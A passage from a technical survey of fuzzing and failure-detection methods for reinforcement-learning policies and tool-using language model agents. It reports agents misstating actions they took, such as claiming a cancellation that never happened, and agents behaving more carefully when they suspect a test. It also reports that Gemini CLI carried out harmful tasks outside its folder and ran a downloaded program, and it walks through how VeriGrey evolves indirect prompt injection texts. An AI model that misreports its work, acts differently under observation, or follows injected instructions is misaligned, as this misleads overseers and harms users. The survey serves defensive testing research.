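The policy learns from a replay buffer, a store of recorded steps. For each fuzzer, Kang and colleagues filled a buffer with 10,000 steps from the crashes it found and 90,000 from the policy's original training. They made each crash step ten times as likely to be sampled as an original step, so slightly more than half of the training samples came from crashes.

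They then fuzzed each retrained policy for another 12 hours with each method and ran it on 1,000 random tests, 16 of which the original policy had failed. The table gives the number of crashes that three of the methods found, followed by the results of the 1,000 tests. A failure is new if the original policy had passed that test.

| Crashes used for retraining | Random testing | MDPFuzz | Quality-diversity search | Failures in 1,000 tests | New failures |
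|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 4,399 | 8,952 | 2,418 | 16 | – |
| Random testing | 4,044 | 6,763 | 1,179 | 26 | 20 |
| MDPFuzz | 3,927 | 7,203 | 983 | 13 | 9 |
| Quality-diversity search | 5,062 | 11,702 | 1,414 | 19 | 15 |
| CureFuzz | 6,502 | 11,291 | 1,023 | 17 | 13 |
| Diffusion generator | 5,613 | 10,323 | 2,487 | 13 | 11 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 3,629 | 8,353 | 496 | 16 | 14 |

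Kang and colleagues credit quality-diversity search with the largest gain, because it found 41.5 per cent fewer crashes after the policy had trained on crashes from that search. But the search found even fewer when the policy had trained on crashes from any of four of the other five methods. The drop is therefore weak evidence of how useful the search's crashes are for training. Random testing and MDPFuzz both found more crashes in the policy trained on the search's crashes than in the original policy.

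Only the policy retrained on SeqDivFuzz's crashes did better against all six methods, although SeqDivFuzz had found just 85. Kang and colleagues suggest that these crashes are more useful because SeqDivFuzz discards redundant tests.

In the 1,000 random tests, every retrained policy passed most of the 16 that the original failed, but each also failed between 9 and 20 that the original passed. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since BipedalWalker has its own randomness. Running the original policy on the same tests again would show how many. The failure counts are too small to rank the policies. Even in the worst case, with 20 new failures and 10 old ones gone, a fair coin flipped 30 times would give a split at least that uneven about one time in ten.

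One way to limit new failures is to keep the original policy and use the retrained one only when needed. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, train a specialist policy on scenarios that a model predicts to be risky. A gate then chooses between the specialist and the original. Failure rates fell by 59 to 67 per cent in walking and manipulation tasks, and by 8 to 25 per cent on benchmarks for robots that follow written instructions. The original policy's behaviour is preserved only where the gate selects it. On two of the benchmarks, the gate also needs simulator data that a real robot would not have.

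### Starting training from confirmed bugs

Recorded crashes show a policy what went wrong, but not what would have worked. It can find that out by practising from the states where it does badly. Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, build this practice into training:

1. Before training, generate 500 or 1,000 pairs of states in which one state is an easier version of the other.
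2. At regular intervals, run the current policy N times from both states in each pair. If it earns less from the easier state in every one of the N comparisons, record that state as a bug.
3. Start up to half of the training runs from recorded bugs, and the rest from ordinary starting states. Use fewer bugs when rewards are fluctuating sharply.

Across six small games and driving tasks, results improved clearly on two (Lunar Lander and Highway), improved slightly on two and were mixed on two. Policies with high rewards became slightly less common. Eniser and colleagues suggest that on hard tasks such as BipedalWalker, training on bugs can make the policy lose its ability to handle ordinary starts, so it goes back and forth without improving.

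The study compared policies with similar rewards. This matters because a bug can also disappear when the policy gets worse at the harder state. But the study seems to have counted the remaining bugs in the same pool of states that supplied the starting states for training, so the improvement may be partly due to practice on those states.

No study seems to have compared training on confirmed bugs with training on raw failures. Kang and colleagues used only validated crashes, and Eniser and colleagues compared their method only with standard training. Confirming bugs should matter most where many failures are unavoidable, as in the Spanner planning tasks, because a policy would learn nothing by practising from states where it cannot succeed. Where nearly every task is solvable, confirming bugs may not be worth the extra work.

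### Warning of a crash

Kang and colleagues trained a monitoring classifier on 25-step sequences of observations and actions, 30 per cent of them from crashes. It identified between 93 and 100 per cent of sequences correctly, even when the crashes came from a different fuzzer than those in its training data. It raised a false alarm on at most 5.2 per cent of normal sequences, and usually on less than 1 per cent.

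The monitor may be less useful than these figures suggest. The crash sequences are the last 25 steps before a fall, when the robot may already be toppling, so the test does not show that a warning would come early enough to help. A monitor can also miss many crashes and still have high accuracy. The one trained on crashes found by random testing was 93.2 per cent accurate when tested with crashes found by CureFuzz, and its false alarm rate was 0.24 per cent. If crashes made up 30 per cent of those test sequences too, it missed about 22 per cent of the crashes.

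Crashes are also much rarer in normal use. A 300-step run contains 12 separate sequences of 25 steps. If each sequence has a false alarm rate of 0.24 per cent, nearly 3 per cent of good runs would set off an alarm. Only 1.6 per cent of runs end in a fall, so most alarms would be false.

A monitor's training data can include unavoidable failures, because a warning is useful whoever is to blame.

### What a clean set of tests proves

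If a policy fails in a fraction p of runs, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn). This falls to 5 per cent when pn is about 3. So if n runs produce no failure, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below

3 / n

If an agent completes 1,000 independent test runs without a failure, and the runs are sampled from the conditions it will face in use, a developer can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. By the same calculation, a company would need to drive a car about 300 million miles without a crash to show that it crashes less than once in 100 million miles.

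The bound holds only if the runs are independent and come from the conditions the policy will meet in use, and if the test oracle detects every failure. It also applies only to the policy that the tester ran, so after retraining the tester must start the count of runs again.

A fairly large test that finds no failures can still miss serious ones. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck in a simulation where another vehicle cuts in front and random noise distorts that vehicle's apparent position. The truck had no collisions in 2,000 runs, which puts the collision rate below 0.15 per cent for this manoeuvre and noise. Adaptive stress testing then caused collisions in 94.6 per cent of 300 runs. A diffusion model trained to produce dangerous noise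 caused nine collisions in another 300 runs.

These results do not conflict, because both methods favour noise that random sampling hardly ever produces. Neither percentage measures how often the truck would crash on the road.

Warner and colleagues class four of the nine collisions as unavoidable because avoiding them would have taken harder braking than the truck can manage. But on average, the braking required exceeded the truck's limit only 0.23 seconds before impact, so braking earlier might have prevented these collisions.

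Fuzzing results give no such bound, because a fuzzer chooses its tests based on earlier ones. On BipedalWalker, for example, tests chosen by quality-diversity search were about three times as likely as random ones to make the same policy crash. Fuzzing can instead understate the failure rate. If a fuzzer runs 10,000 tests on near-copies of a few easy seeds and finds nothing, the 3/n rule would give a bound of 0.03 per cent, but the tester has learned almost nothing about other starting states.

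### Sampling where failures are likely

Importance sampling lets a tester concentrate on dangerous situations and still estimate the ordinary failure rate. The tester draws starting states x from a chosen distribution q instead of the real one, p, and gives each failure a weight to correct for this:

estimated failure rate = (1 / n) × the sum of p(x) / q(x) over all failed runs

Suppose 1 per cent of a car's trips are on ice, and the policy crashes on 10 per cent of those and never on dry roads. The true crash rate is 0.1 per cent, so 1,000 ordinary trips would produce about one crash. If the tester instead makes half of the 1,000 trips icy, about 50 will end in a crash. Each crash has a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02, so the estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.02 / 1,000, which is again 0.1 per cent but much more precise.

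Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, applied this to a simulated racing car and a simulated humanoid. They trained a network f to predict the probability of failure, f(x), from each starting state x. To choose a test, they drew x from the real distribution and accepted it with probability √f(x), which would give the most precise estimate if f were exact.

The humanoid fell only once in about 110,000 runs, far too rarely to train the network. Uesato and colleagues therefore used records of earlier, weaker versions of the same agent, which fell more often. This assumes that the weaker versions fail in similar situations to the final one, and *DreamTest* warns that they may not.

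It worked well on both tasks. To get within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95 per cent of the time, Uesato and colleagues needed the following numbers of runs:

| Task | Random testing | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 |

Finding one humanoid failure took about 33 runs with the same network. Estimating the failure rate takes far more runs because the estimate must account for every kind of failure, including those to which the network assigns a low probability.

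The estimate is right on average only if q gives some chance to every state where the policy can fail. If that chance is very small, almost every individual estimate can still be too low. Suppose the policy also crashes on one dry trip in 2,000, which raises the true rate to 0.15 per cent, and the tester makes 99.9 per cent of the test trips icy. A set of 1,000 tests then contains about one dry trip, which will almost certainly end without a crash, so the estimate will be about 0.1 per cent. About once in 2,000 such sets, the dry trip ends in a crash with a weight of 990, and the estimate jumps to 99 per cent.

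Uesato and colleagues accept this risk and say their network usually errs towards predicting too many failures because it learned from weaker agents. They also suggest running random tests alongside it, and using the estimate from those tests if they find at least several failures.

The tester also has to know both p and q. That is easy when the tester designs q, but the probability that MDPFuzz generates a particular mutant depends on all the tests before it, so its stored crashes cannot simply be reweighted afterwards.

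Extreme weights remain a problem in later work. He et al. use importance sampling to evaluate robot policies, and warn that weights can become very large when the tester changes the probabilities at every step. If the ratio of the original probability to the tester's is 1.1 at each of 100 steps, the weight of the run is about 14,000. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) describes another difficulty, in which a distribution meant to cover two separate kinds of failure puts many of its samples in the unlikely region between them. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with guarantees for a finite number of samples. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) applies importance sampling to the output of language models, where poor coverage again makes the weights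 unstable.

### Estimating what testing has not yet reached

Ecologists estimate how many species they have missed from the number they have seen only once. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applies the same idea to fuzzing, with the paths that inputs take through a program as the species. If f₁ is the number of paths that exactly one input has taken, the chance that the next input takes a new path is about

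f₁ / n

To see why, suppose we set aside one of the n inputs at random. Its path is new only if no other input took it, which is true of f₁ of the n inputs.

Böhme ran a fuzzer on a program that decodes JPEG images. After a day it had tried 124.8 million inputs without a crash, and 95 paths had come up exactly once. Dividing 95 by 124.8 million gives an estimated probability of about 8 × 10⁻⁷ that the next input takes a new path. A first crash would count as a new path, so the probability that the next input causes one can be no higher than the probability of finding a new path.

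If the inputs were independent, the 3/n rule would put the crash probability below 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, about thirty times lower. Böhme's estimate has the advantage of covering all unseen behaviour, including errors that the oracle would not recognise.

This estimate too assumes independent inputs from a fixed distribution, and it applies only to inputs that the fuzzer could generate from its seeds. Coverage guidance breaks the first assumption, because each new seed makes nearby inputs more likely. Böhme's first experiments suggested that the estimates were still reasonably accurate. But *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the estimates substantially understate the risk, and that a tester who relies on them may stop orders of magnitude too early.

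The problem remains unsolved. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) tested three estimators designed for coverage-guided fuzzing. One was typically at least 100 times too low on every program, while the other two were on average about 30 and 70 times too high. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) proposes experiments to check whether a related estimate, of how much code a fuzzer can reach, becomes reliable late in a campaign.

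No study seems to have tried such estimates on decision-making policies. Fuzzers for policies also choose tests adaptively. The tester would also have to decide what counts as a species. In a task with continuous states, nearly every trajectory is unique, so if each counted as its own species, the estimate would stay close to 1 however long the test ran. If the only species were "success" and "failure", it would fall to 0 after two successful runs. A useful grouping would have to be coarser than the first and finer than the second, and the estimate would depend heavily on which grouping the tester chose.

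## Can tool-using language model agents be fuzzed in the same way?

Testers can fuzz language model agents with the same loop of mutating, running and selecting, but they have to redefine most of its parts. A tool-using agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools, such as a search engine, a mailbox or a command line, and reading the results. The policy consists of the model, its written instructions and the program that connects the model to the tools. A trajectory is the sequence of messages and tool calls in one run.

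| Part of the loop | Control policy | Tool-using agent |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Positions, speeds, terrain | A request, plus the files, accounts and databases within the agent's reach |
| Mutation | Small changes to numbers | New wording, different stored data, different tool responses |
| Coverage | States visited | Tools called, and their order |
| Failure | Collision, fall, missed goal | Broken rule, harmful action, unfinished task |
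| Reset | Restart the simulator | Restore everything the agent may have changed |

Testing an agent requires suitable stored data as well as a suitable request. For example, an airline's agent can break the rule against changing a stranger's booking only if the database contains a booking that the person asking does not own. *AgenTest* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extracts business rules from a customer-service agent's instructions and tool descriptions. For each rule, it searches the database for a record that meets the rule's conditions, or edits one until it does. A second language model then plays the customer and varies its behavior, for instance by agreeing to a change before the agent has listed the details.

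Mutating the text itself is harder. Fuzzers for ordinary programs flip bits and insert random blocks, which turns a request into gibberish. In *ToolFuzz*, Milev, Balunović and colleagues (2025) ran American Fuzzy Lop, a well-known fuzzer, on an agent's tool for several hours and did not get a single realistic request. Most fuzzers for agents therefore use another language model to write the mutated requests. A tester can also leave the request unchanged and change what a tool returns, such as the text of a web page or an error message.

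### Tool calls as coverage

Branch coverage reveals little about an agent's behavior, for the same reason that it reveals little about a neural network that drives a car. An agent that reads a file and one that overwrites it may run the same surrounding code, because the language model makes the choice. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses the sequence of tool calls instead of branch coverage.

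VeriGrey looks for weaknesses to indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email. The tester plays the attacker. Each campaign has one ordinary user task and several harmful tasks that the injected text tries to bring about:

1. Run the agent with a standard injected text for each harmful task, and record which tools it calls and in what order.
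2. Pick a stored text and have a language model rewrite it.
3. Run the agent with the new text. If the agent carries out the harmful task, save the text as a finding.
4. If it does not, keep the text as a new seed only if the agent made a sequence of tool calls that no earlier run contained.

A seed's energy, the number of rewritten copies it gets, goes up by one for each of three things: a new tool, a new transition between tools, and a new sequence. Suppose an email agent's earlier runs were "search, read" and "search, read, send", and VeriGrey compares only tool names.

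| Tools in the new run | New tool | New transition | New sequence | Rewritten copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| search, read | No | No | No | None (dropped) |
| read, send | No | No | Yes | 1 |
| search, send | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| search, read, delete | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |

Three copies is the maximum. A fuzzer for ordinary programs can afford tens of thousands per seed.

The result depends on what counts as the same call. VeriGrey logs each tool's name and arguments. If the comparison used both, searches for "March invoice" and "invoice March" would count as different calls, and nearly every run would be new. But if it used only names, deleting one draft and deleting a whole mailbox would count as the same call.

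### Does this feedback find more failures?

Zhang and colleagues tested VeriGrey on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, messaging, travel booking and banking. They ran one campaign for each of the benchmark's 97 user tasks, with an average of 8.7 harmful tasks per campaign and at most 100 runs of the agent. The agent used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model several generations behind the current ones. To measure each part's contribution, they switched off the tool feedback and VeriGrey's method of rewriting one at a time. The table shows the percentage of harmful tasks that the agent carried out at least once.

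| Version | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full VeriGrey | 88.1 | 30.1 | 43.3 | 70.7 |
| Without tool feedback | 79.1 | 20.2 | 21.6 | 59.6 |
| Without its method of rewriting | 60.2 | 10.1 | 13.4 | 44.0 |
| Simpler fuzzer with neither | 55.2 | 7.6 | 11.3 | 37.7 |

Removing the feedback cut the overall rate from 70.7 to 59.6 per cent, and halved the rate on hard tasks. Zhang and colleagues point out that hard tasks usually take more steps, and that the feedback favours texts that lead to long and complex sequences of calls. Tool calls then work like the branches in the toy program that crashes on "bad!". An agent must find and open a document before forwarding it, so a run that stops after opening the document is still progress.

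The ablation may overstate the value of coverage, though. In VeriGrey, the language model that rewrites the text also receives the record of tool calls. The version without feedback seems to lose this record too, so some of the drop may come from the rewriting model having less information about the failed attempt.

The bottom two rows of the table give another estimate of feedback's effect. Both versions lack VeriGrey's method of rewriting, and only one uses feedback. Their results differ by 6.3 percentage points overall and 2.1 on hard tasks, although their mutations also differ somewhat. Feedback apparently does little for hard tasks unless the mutations are already good.

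With 97 campaigns, the overall drop of 11 points is unlikely to be due to chance. The figures for hard tasks are less certain because all campaigns in the same AgentDojo environment share the same harmful tasks, so these figures may depend on a small number of distinct tasks.

Even so, this is better evidence for coverage guidance than the work on control policies has produced. MDPFuzz generally did at least as well without its novelty score. One likely reason for the difference is that MDPFuzz can also use the reward, which often shows how close a run came to failing and is a better guide than novelty. VeriGrey has no reward, only a record of whether the agent carried out the harmful task, so without the tool calls all unsuccessful attempts would look the same. Recording tool calls also takes almost no time, unlike computing MDPFuzz's densities.

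AgenTest had less success with a different kind of feedback. It records which customer behaviours exposed broken rules and uses those more often. Over 1,512 runs, this exposed violations of 89 rules, compared with 84 when the tool picked behaviours at random. Violations occurred in 7.7 per cent of runs with the records and 6.9 per cent without, a difference of about 12 runs that could easily be chance. Varying the customer's behaviour mattered far more. With a plain, cooperative customer, Quan and colleagues found violations of only 6 rules in 504 runs. In both studies, good mutations contributed more than feedback did.

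### Five measures of coverage

A tester may also want to know how thorough a set of tests was, whether or not a fuzzer produced it. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, defines five measures, each between 0 and 1:

- **Tool coverage** is the share of the agent's tools that it used in at least one test.
- **Path coverage** is the number of different sequences of actions and tools in the tests, divided by an estimate of how many sequences are possible.
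- **State coverage** is 1 − e^(−n/λ), where n is the number of different situations the agent reached, after grouping similar ones, and λ is the number a tester would expect for this kind of agent.
- **Boundary coverage** is the share of extreme values, such as an empty list or the longest permitted text, that the agent passed to its tools.
- **Model coverage** is the share of language models included in the tests, out of all those the agent should work with.

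The estimate for path coverage comes from ecology, like Böhme's estimate of unseen program behaviour. If the tests contain d different paths, of which f₁ occurred once and f₂ occurred twice, the estimated total is

d + f₁² / (2f₂)

Suppose 20 paths have occurred, 8 of them once and 4 twice. The estimated total is 20 + 64/8 = 28, so path coverage is 71 per cent. If the next run takes a new path, d rises to 21 and f₁ to 9. The estimated total rises to about 31, and path coverage falls to 67 per cent even though the tests have covered more paths. Bhardwaj acknowledges that this can happen in small test suites.

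AgentAssay multiplies the five measures and takes the fifth root, so a zero on any measure makes the combined score zero. To create the next test, it picks the measure furthest below its target and generates an input meant to raise that measure, such as a request that should need a tool not yet used.

Model coverage has no counterpart in the fuzzers for control policies, but it is worth measuring. Quan and colleagues ran the same customer-service tests with two language models and found violations of 89 rules with one and 121 with the other. A developer who switches models therefore has to repeat the tests.

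It is still unclear whether higher coverage on these measures means finding more faults. Bhardwaj argues that it should, but leaves experiments with deliberately introduced faults to later work. The runs in the existing experiments were also short, averaging 106 to 561 tokens (pieces of words) depending on the model.

### Runs that vary

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so an agent may pass a test once and fail the same test the next time. Testers of control policies can often fix the simulator's random seed, but testers who access a language model through a company's servers usually have no reliable way to control its randomness.

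AgentAssay repeats each test, calculates a 95 per cent confidence interval for the agent's pass rate, and compares the interval with a chosen threshold. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the threshold and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. Suppose the threshold is 85 per cent and the agent succeeds in 90 per cent of its runs. After 50 runs the interval extends from about 79 to 96 per cent, so the result is inconclusive, and it is still inconclusive after 100 runs. The agent passes only after about 200 runs, when the lower end of the interval rises just above 85 per cent.

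Sequential testing saves runs by checking the evidence after each one. Suppose the tester wants to distinguish an agent that passes 90 per cent of runs from one that passes 80 per cent. A pass is 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125 times as likely from the better agent, and a failure is 0.2 / 0.1 = 2 times as likely from the worse one. The tester starts with a ratio of 1, multiplies it by 1.125 after each pass, divides it by 2 after each failure, and stops when it is high enough to accept the agent or low enough to reject it. At the error rates that Bhardwaj uses, 20 passes in a row are enough to accept the agent, and each failure means it needs about six more.

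In the AgentAssay experiments, this cut the number of runs from 100 to 22. But the agents passed every run, so the procedure stopped about as early as it could. For an agent whose true pass rate is exactly 90 per cent, Bhardwaj expects about 52 runs.

A fuzzer with a budget of 100 runs could give only four mutated tests 22 runs each. VeriGrey counts a harmful task as achieved if the agent carries it out at least once. This is reasonable for a security test, because one leaked password is enough to do damage, but it makes the success rate depend on the number of attempts. A text that works 5 per cent of the time has a 43 per cent chance of working at least once in 11 runs.

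Randomness also affects the feedback. If an agent takes an unusual path once in 20 runs whatever the input, the fuzzer will save the latest mutated input as a seed when that path appears, even though the mutation didn't cause it. Rerunning each new seed would catch this but use up much of the budget.

### Following chains of tools

*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) guides its search by selecting in advance which sequences of tools to test, rather than by novelty. It looks for security flaws that arise when an agent passes data from one tool to another, even if each tool seems harmless by itself. It first analyses the tools' code to find chains in which outside data could reach a sensitive operation. For each chain, it writes a request that should lead the agent through it, compares the actual tool calls with the intended ones, and repairs the request where they differ. Finally,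 it tests whether the flaw is real.

The team applied this to 20 popular open-source agents with 998 tools between them. They confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the agents. Of these, 302 involved more than one tool, so testing tools one at a time would have missed most of the vulnerabilities. The study took 68 hours and 121 million tokens, or about 330,000 tokens per vulnerability.

Getting the agent to follow a chain was a large part of the work. On a sample of 200 chains, the agent followed the intended chain in 27 per cent of runs with the first version of a request and in 95 per cent with the repaired version. Without the repairs, Wu and colleagues confirmed only 96 vulnerabilities. They accepted a request as stable if it worked five times in a row, which is a fairly weak check, because a request that works 87 per cent of the time has an even chance of passing it.

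Working from a target list also limits ChainFuzzer, which has to read the tools' code and can find only the kinds of flaw its analysis looks for. VeriGrey needs only a record of tool calls and may reach sequences that nobody listed, but it uses many runs on sequences that reveal no flaw.

### Fuzzing the tools instead of the agent

ToolFuzz looks for defects in an agent's tools and their documentation, not in the agent. It first fuzzes a tool to find arguments that crash it. A language model then writes a natural request that would lead an agent to use those arguments, and ToolFuzz runs the agent to check whether the crash happens. It found 41 different errors with 3,297 requests. Simply asking a language model for requests likely to break the tool found about as many errors, but took 20,000 to 29,000 requests.

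ToolFuzz also looks for wrong answers by sending the agent differently worded requests with the same meaning, though 46 per cent of the cases it flagged were false alarms. In one real case, an agent searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for work from 2020 and got a paper from 2024. The tool's documentation did not explain how to search by date. Milev and colleagues added the explanation without changing the agent itself, and the agent then found a paper from 2020.

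Code coverage becomes useful again for tool-using agents, because most tools are ordinary programs. *ToFu* (2026) presents a fuzzer that measures which parts of a tool's code the test inputs exercise. The fuzzer tests one call at a time, and the paper leaves defects that take several dependent calls to trigger for future work.

### A hundred runs instead of hundreds of thousands

The biggest practical difference from control policies is that language model agents are tested far fewer times. VeriGrey limits each campaign to 100 runs, or about 11 for each harmful task. Kang and colleagues' random testing completed more than 400,000 runs of a walking robot in 12 hours, and even the slow CARLA simulator allowed about 2,400.

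Bhardwaj estimates that a complex run with a leading model costs between $5 and $15. Even at $5 per run, a campaign with as many runs as the robot campaign would cost more than $2 million. Simple runs are far cheaper. The 7,605 trials in the AgentAssay experiments cost $227 in total, or about three cents each.

Zhang and colleagues limited their test of VeriGrey on Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, to 50 runs for each group of five harmful tasks, because this agent makes more tool and model calls per run. VeriGrey succeeded on nine of the ten tasks and the simpler fuzzer on six. This difference is too small to show much by itself, but it agrees with the AgentDojo results.

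A small test budget rules out methods that need thousands of tests to learn what is normal, such as MDPFuzz's mixture models. It also makes finding no failures weaker evidence of reliability, because by the 3/n rule even 100 independent runs without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate as high as about 3 per cent.

Text also lacks a simple measure of distance. MDPFuzz's sensitivity score depends on the size of a nudge, which is easy to measure for a car's position but not for a sentence. Adding "not" to an instruction changes one word and reverses the meaning, while a complete rewording may change nothing important. A fuzzer therefore can't easily measure how close a mutated request is to a known failure, and a tester can't group failures by comparing their inputs. To avoid counting the same failure repeatedly, Quan and colleagues count each broken rule once, however many runs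 break it.

A language model may recognise that it is being tested. If an agent behaves more carefully when it suspects a test, a fuzzer will miss failures that would occur in normal use. Mutation could make this suspicion more likely by producing requests and data that look artificial.

### Keeping tests away from real systems

A tester can restart the simulator after a simulated car crashes, but an agent with a command line or a web browser can do damage that a restart does not undo. For example, it could upload a malicious package to a public software repository, where strangers might install it before anyone noticed. If the test environment's isolation from real systems fails, an agent that has been told it is in a simulation may also be less careful.

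Restricting an agent's own tools may not be enough to contain it. Gemini CLI restricts many of its tools to the project folder, but Zhang and colleagues found that it does not restrict its command line in this way. In their tests, Gemini CLI carried out four of the five harmful tasks that involved operations outside the folder. While attempting the fifth, it downloaded a program from the internet and ran it.

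Fuzzing is probably riskier than an ordinary evaluation because it runs the agent many times and, in VeriGrey's case, favours inputs that lead to previously unseen tool calls.

Testers have to restore the starting state after each run, because a file the agent deleted in one test could change the result of the next. Zhang and colleagues ran Gemini CLI in a new container, a sealed-off software environment, for each run. Quan and colleagues reset the database, the simulated customer and the conversation every time. Testers also have to keep the agent away from real accounts, websites and services during the run, and a container with an open internet connection does not do this. Simulated services solve that problem, but a mailbox with six messages or a website with no other visitors may make the test easier to recognise.

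## How can a test tell that a language model agent has failed?

Testers mostly use three kinds of oracle for tool-using agents. They compare the final state of the environment with the expected one, apply rules to the agent's tool calls, or ask another language model to judge the run.

Suppose a customer asks an online shop for a refund on a €120 order. The shop's procedure requires the agent to verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy, run an eligibility check, refund the authorised amount and reply. The agent skips the eligibility check and refunds €120. The customer happens to be eligible, so the refund and the reply are the same as in a correct run. But the agent was right only by luck, and it may also refund a customer who is not eligible.

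| Oracle | What it examines | Verdict on this refund | What else it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| State check | The database after the run | Pass | False statements to the customer |
| Rules | Tool calls and their results | Fail, if a rule requires the check | Anything that no rule covers |
| Model judge, reply only | The request and the reply | The same as for a correct run | Every fault that leaves the reply unchanged |
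| Model judge, all steps | The whole run | Usually fail | False statements in the reply |

### State checks and rules

τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks, uses a state check. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, had GPT-5 re-examine runs that τ-bench had counted as successes. Depending on the agent and the type of task, it found problems in 27 to 78 per cent of them. The agents had broken the company's rules, misstated its policy, made up details or ignored what the customer wanted. Cao and colleagues read all 131 such cases from the airline tasks and confirmed 94 to 95 per cent. They checked only problems that GPT-5 had reported, so the true share may be higher.

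State checks can also reject good runs. Cao and colleagues found a few τ-bench tasks with a legitimate alternative solution that the expected database state did not allow for.

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated refund desk with the procedure described above, and a checker with eight rules. One rule reports any refund issued without a successful eligibility check, so it catches the example. The checker found every instance of four kinds of fault. It missed two other kinds entirely because no rule required the agent to read the refund policy and none examined the reply.

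Adding rules can create false alarms. Mohammadi later wrote a ninth rule that required the tool calls to follow a fixed order. It caught all the runs in which the agent had not read the policy and raised no false alarms on correct scripted runs. But when the agent was a language model, the rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the first eight had passed. In 25 of these, the agent had referred the case to a human more than once, which is clumsy but not against the shop's procedure.

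A rule checker can also contain ordinary bugs. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) used rules to label 1,980 τ-bench runs. When the researchers independently rewrote the rules, they found that the first version had paired some tool calls with the results of other calls.

### Judging runs with known faults

To measure how good a judge is, a tester has to know which runs are faulty. Mohammadi took scripted runs that follow the procedure correctly, changed one step in each, and replayed the result in the simulator. This produced 300 faulty runs, 50 for each of six faults, which Mohammadi mixed with 100 correct ones. Every label is therefore known without human reviewers, and every faulty run has a correct original for comparison.

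The main judge was Qwen2.5 14B, a small open model from 2024. In one version, it read only the request and the reply and decided whether the reply resolved the request. In the other, it read the whole run and had to check each step against the procedure.

Recall is the share of faulty runs that a judge flags. Paired discrimination also takes the correct originals into account:

paired discrimination = (pairs where the judge flags only the faulty run − pairs where it flags only the original) / all pairs

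A judge scores 1 if it flags every faulty run and no original runs, and 0 on average if it can't tell the two apart, however many runs it flags.

| Fault | Reply changes? | Reply-only judge: recall | Reply-only judge: paired | Step judge: recall | Step judge: paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Asks for the policy on a made-up product | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
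| Skips the eligibility check | No | 74% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Refunds more than the authorised amount | No | 76% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Stops before finishing | Yes | 100% | 0.66 | 96% | 0.96 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | 0.16 | 18% | 0.18 |

The invented promises show how the calculation works. In the 50 pairs, the reply-only judge flagged both runs 15 times, only the faulty run 10 times, only the original twice, and neither 23 times. Its recall was (15 + 10) / 50, or 50 per cent. This overstates how well it detected invented promises, because it also flagged 17 of the 50 originals, which contained no such promise. Its paired discrimination was (10 − 2) / 50 = 0.16.

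With the first four faults, the reply-only judge received the same text for the faulty run and its original, and gave both the same verdict every time. Its recall of 34 to 76 per cent on these faults only reflects how often it objected to correct replies. For example, it flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds, but none of the 50 correct runs in which the agent refused a refund because the request came too late, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. Recall was highest for the two faults that Mohammadi inserted only into runs where a refund was due.

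A better model cannot fix this, because the reply-only judge has no information about these faults. When Mohammadi reran the same model and prompt on a newer version of its serving software, recall on these four faults fell to 20–26 per cent, and paired discrimination stayed at zero.

High recall can be just as misleading when the judge reads everything. Llama 3.1 8B, an even smaller model, had to check each step and flagged 397 of the 400 runs, so its recall was 99 per cent but its paired discrimination was about zero.

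The larger model did much better with the same instructions. It flagged all 200 faulty runs in which the reply had not changed and none of the 100 correct runs, but 100 correct runs are too few to rule out a false alarm rate as high as 3.6 per cent. At that rate, if 5 per cent of an agent's runs were faulty, about 40 per cent of the judge's alarms would be false.

The model's instructions also affected which faults it reported. In a later experiment, the model read every step but was told to report a fault only if the reply gave it a reason to. It still flagged every refund that skipped the check or exceeded the authorised amount, but only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent had looked up the order twice instead of reading the policy.

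Artificial faults may also be easier to spot than real ones. Mohammadi had the same 14B model act as the agent in 60 further runs, 13 of which failed the rules or ended in the wrong outcome. The agent had stopped too early in all 13, but the step judge flagged only 6 of them, compared with 44 of the 50 artificial early stops. The artificial runs ended with a message that the agent was still looking into the request, while the 7 real failures that the judge missed ended with a reply that sounded like a resolution. This is a small sample from one weak agent, but it suggests that the table's figures are optimistic for early stops.

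### Checking what the agent says it did

The step judge missed 41 of the 50 invented promises, for which Mohammadi had used four different sentences. It flagged the sentence about an apology voucher all 8 times, but the other three only once in 42 runs combined. In one run, the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere else in the run. The judge marked all six steps correct and passed the run with 92 per cent confidence.

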